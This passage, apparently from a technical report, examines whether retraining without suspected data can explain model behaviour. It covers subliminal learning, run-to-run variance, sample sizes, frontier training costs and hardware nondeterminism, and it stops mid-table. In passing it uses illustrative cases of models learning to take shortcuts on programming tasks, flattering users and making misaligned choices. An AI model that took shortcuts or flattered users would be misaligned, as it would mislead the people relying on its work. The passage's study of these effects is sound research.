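Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The addition's capacity depends on a number called the rank. In open-weight models, the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased, and it vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions in the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training,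 but in only 13% when the test had none. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

These results make it doubtful that subliminal learning is a large effect in ordinary pretraining, which updates all the weights. But they don't explain away the original findings. The most consistent of those came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because its method is not public. Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and their theorem doesn't rely on LoRA.

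Removing every text about birds from the owl-loving student's fine-tuning data would change nothing, because the data contains none. The remedy is to define R by origin rather than content, and to remove or replace everything that a particular model generated. Cloud and colleagues' controls do this by giving the student the same kind of number lists from a different teacher. The tests should also include prompts like those used in training, or the trait may go unnoticed. Removing data by origin requires records of which model wrote what. Web text often lacks these records, and without them, reading the remaining data cannot establish that the removal was complete.

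### Data that the model generates itself

In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many solutions to a task and then trains on the successful ones. The later training data then depends on the earlier data. Suppose R is a set of fine-tuning conversations that made a model take shortcuts, and that the model went on to train on its own solutions to programming problems. "Training without R" could mean reusing the solutions that the original model wrote, or letting the retrained model write its own. A two-by-two design separates them. The figures show how often the final model takes shortcuts, and are invented:

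| | Solutions by the model trained on R | Solutions by the model trained without R |
|---|---|---|
| Final model trained on R | 40% | 12% |
| Final model not trained on R | 30% | 5% |

Reusing the old solutions gives R an effect of 10 points, from 40% to 30%. Generating new ones gives 35 points, from 40% to 5%. Both figures are correct. The smaller one is R's direct effect, and the larger one also includes what R did by changing the solutions. A developer who wants to know whether to drop R from the next model should generate new solutions, because the next model will also generate new ones.

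Reusing the old solutions also changes the training procedure as well as the data, because reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model according to its own attempts, not another model's. And if both models started from the same pretrained weights, the old solutions might teach the new model to take shortcuts even after a filter had removed every visible shortcut.

Generating new solutions adds randomness, because a few lucky early successes can influence what the model practises next. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate their number lists mattered much more than the training seed. Retraining repeatedly on one generated dataset would therefore miss most of the variation, so each repetition should generate its own data.

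The dependence can extend back through earlier models. Companies routinely train on text generated by earlier versions of their own models or by competitors' models. If R shaped one of those earlier models, deleting R from today's corpus leaves that model's outputs in place. A full test would retrain the earlier model without R, regenerate its outputs, and train today's model on those. Outsiders can't retrain a competitor's model this way if its training data is secret.

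Developers also choose data in response to what a model does. If R made an early version rude, they may have written thousands of polite examples to correct it. Researchers can keep those examples or leave them out, but retraining can't show what the developers would have written if the early version had been polite.

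## How much models differ between runs, and how many runs a comparison needs

Training a model twice on the same data gives two models that behave somewhat differently. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion weights on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the models solved 11.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points. Two of these models, picked at random, would typically be about 2 points apart. So if a model trained without R scores 2 points lower than a model trained with it, those two runs can't show whether R made any difference.

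### Two sources of error in a prediction

Suppose someone predicts how a model will behave after training on S, using a datamodel or any other method. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the average squared error of such a prediction, p, into two parts:

average of (p − f(S))² = (p − average of f(S))² + variance of f(S),

where the averages and the variance are over training runs. For example, suppose that training on S is equally likely to produce a model that flatters the user in 22%, 26%, 30% or 34% of its answers (the numbers are invented). The average is 28%. If someone predicts 25%, the squared errors are 9, 1, 25 and 81, which average 29. Of this, 9 comes from predicting 25 instead of 28, and 20 is the variance of the four outcomes.

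A better prediction would eliminate the 9, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the reducible error. They call the 20 irreducible, because the data was the same in all four cases and so can't explain why the outcomes differ.

A retraining experiment compares two runs, and both vary. If each has a variance of 20, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If outcomes are also normally distributed, an experiment with one run on each side would get the sign of a true 5-point effect wrong about one time in five. Averaging over k runs divides the variance by k, which is partly why datamodels predicted averages over 100 runs so much better than single runs.

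### The average model and one particular model

The split separates what the training procedure would produce on average without R from what one existing model would have been like without R. A developer planning the next model needs to know the average, while the answer for the one model matters more to someone investigating that model's behaviour.

Ilyas and Engstrom call the second problem single-model attribution. They fix the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that f(S) has one possible value. The irreducible error is then zero, so a prediction could in principle be exact. Their method, MAGIC, estimates how a change to the training data would affect a particular model by calculation rather than retraining.

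Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the single-model effects over many seeds gives the average effect. The average doesn't determine the effect on any one model, because an average of 5 points could come from an effect of 14 points on one model and −4 on another. Measuring the effect on a particular model by retraining requires its original seed and data order, which outsiders rarely have. Even a rerun with the same seed may not reproduce the original model exactly.

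A large effect on one model is also weak evidence that the content of R mattered. If training is very sensitive to small changes, removing almost any document could change that model's answer to a borderline question. Retraining with the same seed, but with random documents of the same length removed instead, would show whether this is happening.

### Data that changes the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that even the average leaves out something important. Their approach, distributional attribution, defines the effect of R as the difference between the distributions of outcomes from training with and without R. They measure this difference by the change in the average, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of runs, the Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of the gaps between outcomes of the same rank, with the lowest in one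 set matched to the lowest in the other, and so on up to the highest. It increases when the average moves or the spread changes.

In the one-dimensional regression problem, the most influential point by Wasserstein distance was the one whose removal made the retrained models' predictions vary more between runs, even though removing a different point moved the average prediction more. A plausible explanation is that the other points don't constrain part of the learned curve, so without this point each run fits that part differently.

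A change in the spread between runs matters to anyone who will train only one model. Suppose every run with R gives harmful answers 10% of the time, while half the runs without R do so 1% of the time and the other half 19%. Removing R doesn't change the average, but someone who trains a single model without it can't predict which of the two rates they will get.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared the measures on two small networks, one that predicts the strength of concrete and one that classifies handwritten digits. They chose 20 random tenths of the data and trained 50 models with each one removed. The removals that changed the average most were rarely those that changed the variance most. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for concrete and 11% for digits, about what would be expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a variance estimated from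 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

### How many runs a difference needs

Most experiments still compare averages, and a standard formula gives the number of runs they need. Let s be the standard deviation between runs trained on the same data, and d the true difference between the two arms (the runs with R and the runs without it). Researchers usually choose a 5% significance level and 80% power. At those settings, an experiment would find a difference only 5% of the time if R had no effect, and would detect a true difference of size d four times out of five.

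With n runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)².

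| True difference | Runs per arm | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2s | 4 | 6 |
| d = s | 16 | 17 |
| d = s/2 | 63 | 64 |

The correction is needed because researchers usually have to estimate s from the same few runs. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Detecting an effect a tenth the size of s would take about 1,570 runs per arm, and single examples often have smaller effects.

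With only one run per arm, the true difference has to be about 4s for 80% power. The researchers also need an estimate of s from elsewhere, because they can't estimate it from a single run. If many runs on the full data already exist, perhaps because several experiments share them, the other arm needs only about half as many runs as the formula gives.

By a similar calculation, detecting that removing R doubled the standard deviation takes about 18 runs per arm if outcomes are bell-shaped.

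Some of the variation in measured behaviour comes from the test rather than from training. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points, and was largest on two mathematics tests that have only 30 and 40 problems. Averaging each model's scores over many repeats of a test reduces this noise and takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, but it doesn't reduce differences between training runs.

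### When sharing a seed helps

Training in pairs that share a seed can reduce the number of runs considerably. How much depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of the two runs in a pair. The difference within a pair has a variance of 2s²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs needed is about

15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (s/d)².

At a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the number of runs to a tenth, apart from the small-sample correction. At zero, it saves nothing.

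The table shows two possible results of removing R, using the four flattery rates from before. The last two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. All the numbers are invented.

| Seed | With R | Without R, outcomes correlated | Without R, outcomes unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 34% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 28% | 23% | 23% |

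In both cases the average drop is 5 points. When the outcomes are correlated, the drops are 6, 4, 4 and 6, with a standard error of about 0.6, so four pairs are enough to establish the effect. When the outcomes are unrelated, the drops are 6, 4, 14 and −4, with a standard error of 3.7, the same as an unpaired comparison would give. The answer to the single-model question also differs. R had a similar effect on every model in the first case, while in the second, removing it produced a 14-point drop in the third model and a 4-point rise in the fourth.

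Pairing works best when the two runs stay close throughout training. This is most likely when R is small, the other batches are unchanged and training is short, as in the leave-one-out experiments on small models. If R is a tenth of the corpus and new text replaces it, the two runs share their initial weights but soon see different batches, and the correlation may be low. Sharing only the data order is not enough either, since the ten models trained by Madaan and colleagues shared it and still differed.

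Researchers can estimate ρ, the correlation between paired runs, from the first few pairs and then decide how many more they need. Sharing a seed takes no extra computation, so there is little reason not to do it. However, a paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one, so it is slightly less likely to detect an effect when there are only three or four pairs and the correlation is low.

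### Early evidence on leave-one-out noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often this noise hides the effect of a single example. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, removed each training image in turn, and retrained from ten different sets of initial weights. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average change at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect. The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

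When Nguyen and colleagues instead started every run from the same initial weights and varied only the batches, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for the photographs. So the initial weights caused most of the noise for the digits, but fixing them reduced it much less for the photographs. A result from one set of initial weights may not hold for another. Larger networks were also noisier. With the initial weights fixed, adding one layer raised the average p-value for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370.

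The figure of 0.692 probably overstates the problem. If removing an image never had any effect, a sound test would give p-values that average 0.5. The figure is probably higher because the researchers estimated the noise by comparing every full-data run with every reduced-data run, even when their initial weights differed, which loses the benefit of pairing runs with the same initial weights.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only where the effect is large compared with the noise, which they found to be rare. Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, describing leave-one-out effects as noisy rather than meaningless. In their experiment with the concrete data, predicted and measured effects were almost uncorrelated in individual runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 once they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even without pairing. The two results are compatible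 because a real effect can take hundreds of runs to measure.

### Variation measured in language models

These image and regression networks are tiny, and language models might be more or less consistent between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. Including the originals, there were ten models of each size, each with its own initial weights and batches.

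Average accuracy on standard tests was similar for most models of the same size, but their individual answers often differed. At the end of training, agreement between models was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For a question with four equally popular options, that means two models would give the same answer about five times in eight. Many of these answers are probably guesses, since the models are small. Still, an experiment that measures one answer to one prompt will need many more runs than one that measures average accuracy over thousands of questions.

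Two of the ten largest models did clearly worse than the others, and both had sudden loss spikes during training. The sample-size formula works poorly with such outliers. If a fifth of all runs go wrong this way, a comparison with one run per arm has a 32% chance of including exactly one bad run, which could look like a large effect of the data. Researchers can set a rule in advance for discarding runs with loss spikes, but they should report how many they discard from each arm, because removing R might itself make training less stable. Stopping bad runs early would save little compute, because Van der Wal and colleagues could predict which runs would underperform from statistics of the weights only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

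The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained are much larger. Each took about 60 hours on 256 A100 processors, or roughly 15,300 A100-hours. The table gives the standard deviation of their final scores on five tests, and the last column applies the formula above to a difference of one percentage point.

| Test | Questions | Average score | s, in points | Runs per arm to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
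| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 12 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 49 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 66 |

At these rates, detecting a one-point difference would take 98 runs and about 1.5 million A100-hours on HumanEval, but only two runs on HellaSwag. These figures are rough because s was estimated from only ten runs. The true s could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, so the required number of runs could be from half to three times as large. Varying the order of the data as well would probably increase s.

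Choosing a better measurement can save more computation than any other decision. Madaan and colleagues tried two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the standard version, the prompt lists four options and the model answers with a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the option the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The standard deviation between runs was 0.49 points for the standard version and 0.12 for the question-only version, so the question-only version would need about a sixteenth as many runs to detect a difference of the same size. The models also scored close to chance on the standard version, which could hide a real effect of the data.

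Madaan and colleagues recommend graded measurements, such as the probability a model assigns to its answer, because they have a higher ratio of average to standard deviation. That ratio can mislead, because a comparison depends on the size of the effect relative to s. On the standard version of MMLU, the graded measurement had a ratio of 348 even though the models did little better than guessing. Stronger evidence for graded measurements is that they changed more steadily in the expected direction during training on most tests, including HumanEval, though they were much less steady on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

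The error bars in most papers can't replace repeated runs. They usually show how much a score would change with a different sample of questions, and much of that uncertainty cancels out because both arms of a comparison answer the same questions. On HellaSwag, the variation between Madaan and colleagues' runs was less than half the standard error from sampling questions, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran LoRA fine-tuning with new seeds and found that training variation was roughly twice as large as the error usually quoted.

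Measured values of s also help in judging experiments that trained only one model per condition. In such experiments, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.8s. Filtering out text about biological threats lowered a 6.9-billion-weight model's multiple-choice score by 7.6 points, which is significant if s is below 2.7 points, about three times the value for ARC-Challenge. Removing text about AI left a four-point gap in misaligned choices after post-training, which is significant only if s is below about 1.4 points.

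## What it costs to train a frontier model again

The largest language models in the experiments described so far had about 7 billion weights, and training one took roughly 15,000 chip-hours. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, can take more than 20,000 times as many chip-hours.

### The price of one run

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. As of September 2026, the largest run with a public estimate was the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some newer runs were probably larger, but developers disclose so little about them that only informal guesses exist for the leading closed models of 2026.

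xAI trained Grok 4 on Nvidia's H100 chips, which can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large run never reach that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose each one manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. The run then takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours.

On 100,000 chips, that is nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $694 million.

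Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million chip-hours and $490 million. It assumes almost the same hourly price, so the difference comes from the chip-hours, which Epoch estimated from known details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Epoch's figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their maximum speed, which seems high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on a similar chip with slower memory and connections. At 25%, the run would cost $1.1 billion. A reasonable range for one run at $2 an hour is therefore half a billion to a little over a billion dollars.

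Chip rental prices rose in 2026, although chips usually become cheaper to rent as they age. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At $2.74, the 347 million chip-hours cost $951 million. Newer chips would not clearly reduce the cost. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier. At that price, a B300 would have to do more than 2.6 times as much work per hour as an H100 to make the run cheaper.

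The same arithmetic, at $2 an hour, gives very different prices for other models:

| Model | Estimated operations | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 million | $47 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 104 million | $208 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $694 million |
| A run five times the size of Grok 4's | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 billion | $3.5 billion |

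Epoch AI calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative. It derived its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the match with the last column doesn't independently confirm the method. The bottom row shows how large the largest run would be a year after Grok 4 if training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.

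### From one run to an experiment

The least expensive counterfactual test is to train one model without the suspected data, R, and compare it with the existing model. This can detect only effects at least about four times the standard deviation between runs, and no developer seems to have published that standard deviation for a frontier model. Six runs with the data and six without would detect an effect half as large.

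The table shows the cost of several experiments on a model the size of Grok 4, again at $2 an hour, assuming that each removal is too small to change the length of the run. The datamodel runs use a random half of the data, so each costs half as much.

| Experiment | Runs | Cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run without R | 1 | $0.7 billion | 5 months |
| Three pairs, with and without R | 6 | $4.2 billion | 2.4 years |
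| Six runs in each arm | 12 | $8.3 billion | 4.8 years |
| Ten suspected sources, six runs without each, and six shared runs on all the data | 66 | $46 billion | 26 years |
| Datamodel with 50 groups of documents | 300 | $104 billion | 59 years |
| Datamodel with as many runs as the one for CIFAR-10 | 300,000 | $104 trillion | 59,000 years |

Retraining a frontier model 300,000 times would cost close to a year's output of the world economy, and that would still be far too few runs to estimate a separate weight for each of several billion documents.

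Researchers can test ten sources with 16 training runs, for a total of $11 billion instead of $46 billion. Each source is included in eight runs and left out of the other eight. For any two sources, four runs include both, four include only the first, four include only the second, and four include neither. Comparing the eight runs that include a source with the eight that don't gives an estimate of its effect. The result is a small linear datamodel with ten weights, and like other linear datamodels, it is less accurate when sources interact.

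These sums are large, but so are the developers' budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. One run the size of Grok 4's would use 1.4% of that, and 12 runs would use 17%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. If it could use all of them for such runs at the assumed speed, it would finish one run in about eight days and 12 in about 100 days.

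Anthropic's budget is smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The 12-run experiment would have used 93% of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. But the models have probably grown too. For a model trained with five times as much compute as Grok 4, the 12 runs would cost $42 billion.

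The largest developers could pay for a single rerun of a model like Grok 4, and perhaps for three pairs of runs. They could not do this for every behaviour that someone wants explained.

### What the chip-hours leave out

If R was in the pretraining data, every retrained model needs its own post-training before researchers can test it as an assistant. Post-training also varies between runs, so it makes sense to repeat it several times on each pretrained model. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for OpenAI's o-series, the company's first reasoning models, took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying models. At that rate, three repeats on each pretrained model would add between 3% and 90% to the compute. Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.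 Denain and Wu assume a much lower share of the chips' maximum speed for this than for pretraining.

The delay is harder to reduce than the expense. With 100,000 chips, a developer would wait about half a year for the result of even one removal, including post-training and testing. By then it may have replaced the model under investigation. Doing all 12 runs at once would avoid the five-year wait of running them one after another, but it would take 1.2 million chips. Single runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

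Companies have been unwilling to wait even for their main products. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 partly because rivals were gaining ground and post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

A rerun also takes chips away from other uses, so the rental price understates the cost to a company that is short of them. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that compute bought at short notice typically costs more. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that average rate, moving $694 million worth of chips from customers to a rerun could lose it nearly $5 billion in revenue.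 The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company would give up its least profitable work first or take chips from other research.

These prices apply only if the developer still has the original data and can still run the original software. If it has deleted some of the data or replaced the software, the old model can no longer serve as the arm with R, because the new run would differ from it in more than R. The smallest experiment then takes two new runs and costs $1.4 billion.

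### Removing post-training data only

Tests are far less expensive when the suspected data belongs to post-training, because the developer pays only for the later stages. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with GPT-4.5, assuming about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With those prices, the same experiments would cost:

| Experiment | R in the pretraining data | R in the post-training data |
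|---|---|---|
| One run | $200 million | $2 million |
| Six runs in each arm | $2.4 billion | $24 million |
| Ten sources, 66 runs | $13 billion | $132 million |
| Datamodel with 50 groups, 300 runs on half the data | $30 billion | $300 million |

The left column leaves out the cost of repeating post-training. The figures are only illustrative, and Epoch AI thinks the true cost of training GPT-4.5 was closer to Grok 4's. But the ratio of 100 to 1 was typical of language models until late 2024, when developers found ways to make much more reinforcement learning worthwhile.

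Since then, post-training has grown much faster than pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new reinforcement learning methods was growing tenfold every four months. In September 2025, it pointed out that this could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the budget. If post-training took half of the budget for a model like Grok 4, one post-training run would cost $347 million, and six runs in each arm would again cost over $4 billion.

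The saving therefore depends on which part of post-training contains R. Fine-tuning on example conversations still takes little compute, so a developer can repeat it many times without a given batch of conversations. Repeating a long course of reinforcement learning without a given set of tasks may now take as much compute as pretraining a frontier model did a few years ago. Only the developer of a closed model can run either test, since nobody else has the checkpoint.

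### Experiments already take most of the research compute

A rerun costs less than developing the model did, because the developer already knows the recipe. Companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs of released models, including running trials at various sizes, generating synthetic data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. To see whether this was typical, they looked at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

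All three shares are uncertain. OpenAI's total comes from documents that journalists saw, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year, and the cost of its final runs is an estimate. The shares also refer to money. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

No comparable breakdown exists for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, but the filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

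The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research compute in 2024 would have paid for six runs the size of Grok 4's. This weakens the argument that developers don't do counterfactual retraining because they lack the compute. They probably expect other experiments to be worth more. A trial that improves the next model benefits all of that model's users, and many such trials presumably compare different training data, though on smaller models. A full rerun would explain one behaviour of a model the company may soon retire.

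### Falling prices and rising budgets

Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that newer reasoning techniques achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training can match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The exact saving varies by benchmark.

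Anyone who wants to know whether a kind of data tends to produce a behaviour in models of a certain ability can run both arms of the experiment with the newer recipe at about a tenth of the price. The newer recipe is much less useful for investigating the older model, because a result obtained with a different recipe might not apply to it. Repeating Grok 4's run will always take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and only cheaper or faster chips can lower the cost. Developers have also kept spending more on their newest models, which are usually the ones people most want to investigate.

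According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. This makes it cheaper to test the retrained models on many thousands of prompts, though testing was never the main expense.

### Which tests are within reach

Leave-one-out retraining of a frontier model is unaffordable for all but a few examples. Building a datamodel of its pretraining data is unaffordable even with the documents divided into only 50 groups. Both methods require so many training runs that no plausible fall in chip prices will make them affordable soon.

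The biggest developers could afford to retrain a frontier model without one large source of pretraining data, though none is known to have published such a test. They could start with a model smaller than their largest. At $2 an hour, six runs in each arm for a model the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cost $567 million, about 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The experiment would also show how much such models differ from run to run, which has not been measured at this scale.

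Researchers routinely compare fine-tuning datasets, and they do the same with pretraining data for small models. Even a model with 7 billion weights costs less than $60,000 to pretrain at October 2026 prices, on the amounts of text that O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues used. Six runs in each arm would cost about $660,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

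## Why a large training run cannot simply be repeated

Repeating a frontier model's training run with the same data, code and seed would probably still produce a different model. The seed fixes only the planned randomness. The hardware and software add further variation, called nondeterminism. It starts as differences in the last digits of a few numbers, but training can amplify these until the two models differ almost as much as models trained from different seeds.

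This matters for counterfactual retraining because the model trained with R often already exists. If repeating its training unchanged would produce a different model, then R can't be the only explanation for how the existing model differs from one trained without R.

### Sums that depend on order

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

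Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so it can't store 100,000,001. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Much of the arithmetic in training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Khatri (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026) measured how much the internal activity of language models changes when the software processes a different number of texts at once. In two models with 8 billion weights, the change was about eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, a format with three more binary digits of precision. Software often keeps running totals in single precision to limit rounding errors, but the totals still depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

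### Where the order changes

A graphics processor performs thousands of calculations at once, and many of them contribute to the same total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. To compute the gradients for attention, the software divides the work among hundreds of processing units on the chip. In the fastest version, each unit adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes. They can finish in a different order each time, which changes how the total is rounded.

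Most other operations on a chip are easier to repeat exactly. The result of a matrix multiplication, for example, varies between runs only if the software splits a single sum between several units, and Qiang and colleagues explain that training on large batches rarely needs this.

A large run also divides every batch among thousands of chips. Each chip computes a gradient from its share, and the system sums these gradients before updating the weights. If a machine fails and the run continues on fewer machines, the system adds the same contributions in different groups. Each remaining chip also gets a larger share of the batch, and the software may sum in a different order for a different batch size. Khatri notes that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, removes variation between runs with the same batch size but does not make results independent of batch size.

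Software libraries often have several programs, called kernels, for the same operation. Some libraries time them at the start of a run and choose the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change the choice. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists kernel selection among the factors besides data and code that determine a model's weights. It also lists software versions, the type of chip, and the scheduling of work across machines, which can change the random numbers a run draws even when the seed is the same.

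### Faults, repairs and timing

Sometimes a chip gets a calculation wrong without triggering an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) study these hardware faults in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some look like ordinary rounding noise, while others make the loss spike or have a lasting effect on the path the weights take. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, the researchers limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step. A rerun would not have the same faults in the same places, and no software setting could reproduce them.

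Engineers also intervene during large runs. Google reported in 2022 that the loss spiked about 20 times during the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. They also tried starting from an earlier checkpoint and training on the batches around a spike, and the spike did not recur. The spike therefore depended on the state of the model as well as the batches.

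Anyone who retrains such a model without R has to decide how to handle these interventions, because the new run may spike at different points or not at all. Skipping the same batches as in the original run keeps the data more similar. Applying the same rule for handling spikes to both runs is closer to what the developer would have done without R, but it requires a written rule, and some interventions may have been judgement calls.

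In reinforcement learning, timing can change the training data. Developers often run this stage asynchronously, with some machines generating answers while others update the weights. An answer may then come from the weights at step 500 or step 501, depending on how fast each machine is working. The model trains on that answer, which affects the answers it generates later.

The hardware may also produce different answers from the same weights. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts and compared the model's token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Khatri had three models continue short texts by always choosing the most probable token. In bfloat16, changing only the number of texts processed together changed the first token for 2.1%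 of the texts, and by the twentieth token 25% of the continuations differed. In single precision, no tokens changed.

### How a rounding error grows

Two copies of a network with slightly different weights compute slightly different gradients, so each training step can move them closer together or further apart. Take a single weight, a learning rate η and a loss with curvature h. If the copies are δ apart before a step, they are about

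(1 − ηh) × δ

apart after it. Where the loss curves upwards like a bowl, h is positive and a small step brings the copies closer. Where it curves downwards like the top of a hill, h is negative and they separate. They also separate if ηh is greater than 2, because each step overshoots the bottom of the bowl. If the gap grew by 1% per step, a difference of one billionth would reach 1 after about 2,080 steps. Real networks have too many interacting weights to follow this formula, but it shows how steps that treat both copies identically can still drive them apart.

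Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared sources of variation in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each source, they trained 100 models and kept everything else fixed. One source was nondeterminism in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of basic operations. In one test, this nondeterminism had changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%.

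| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
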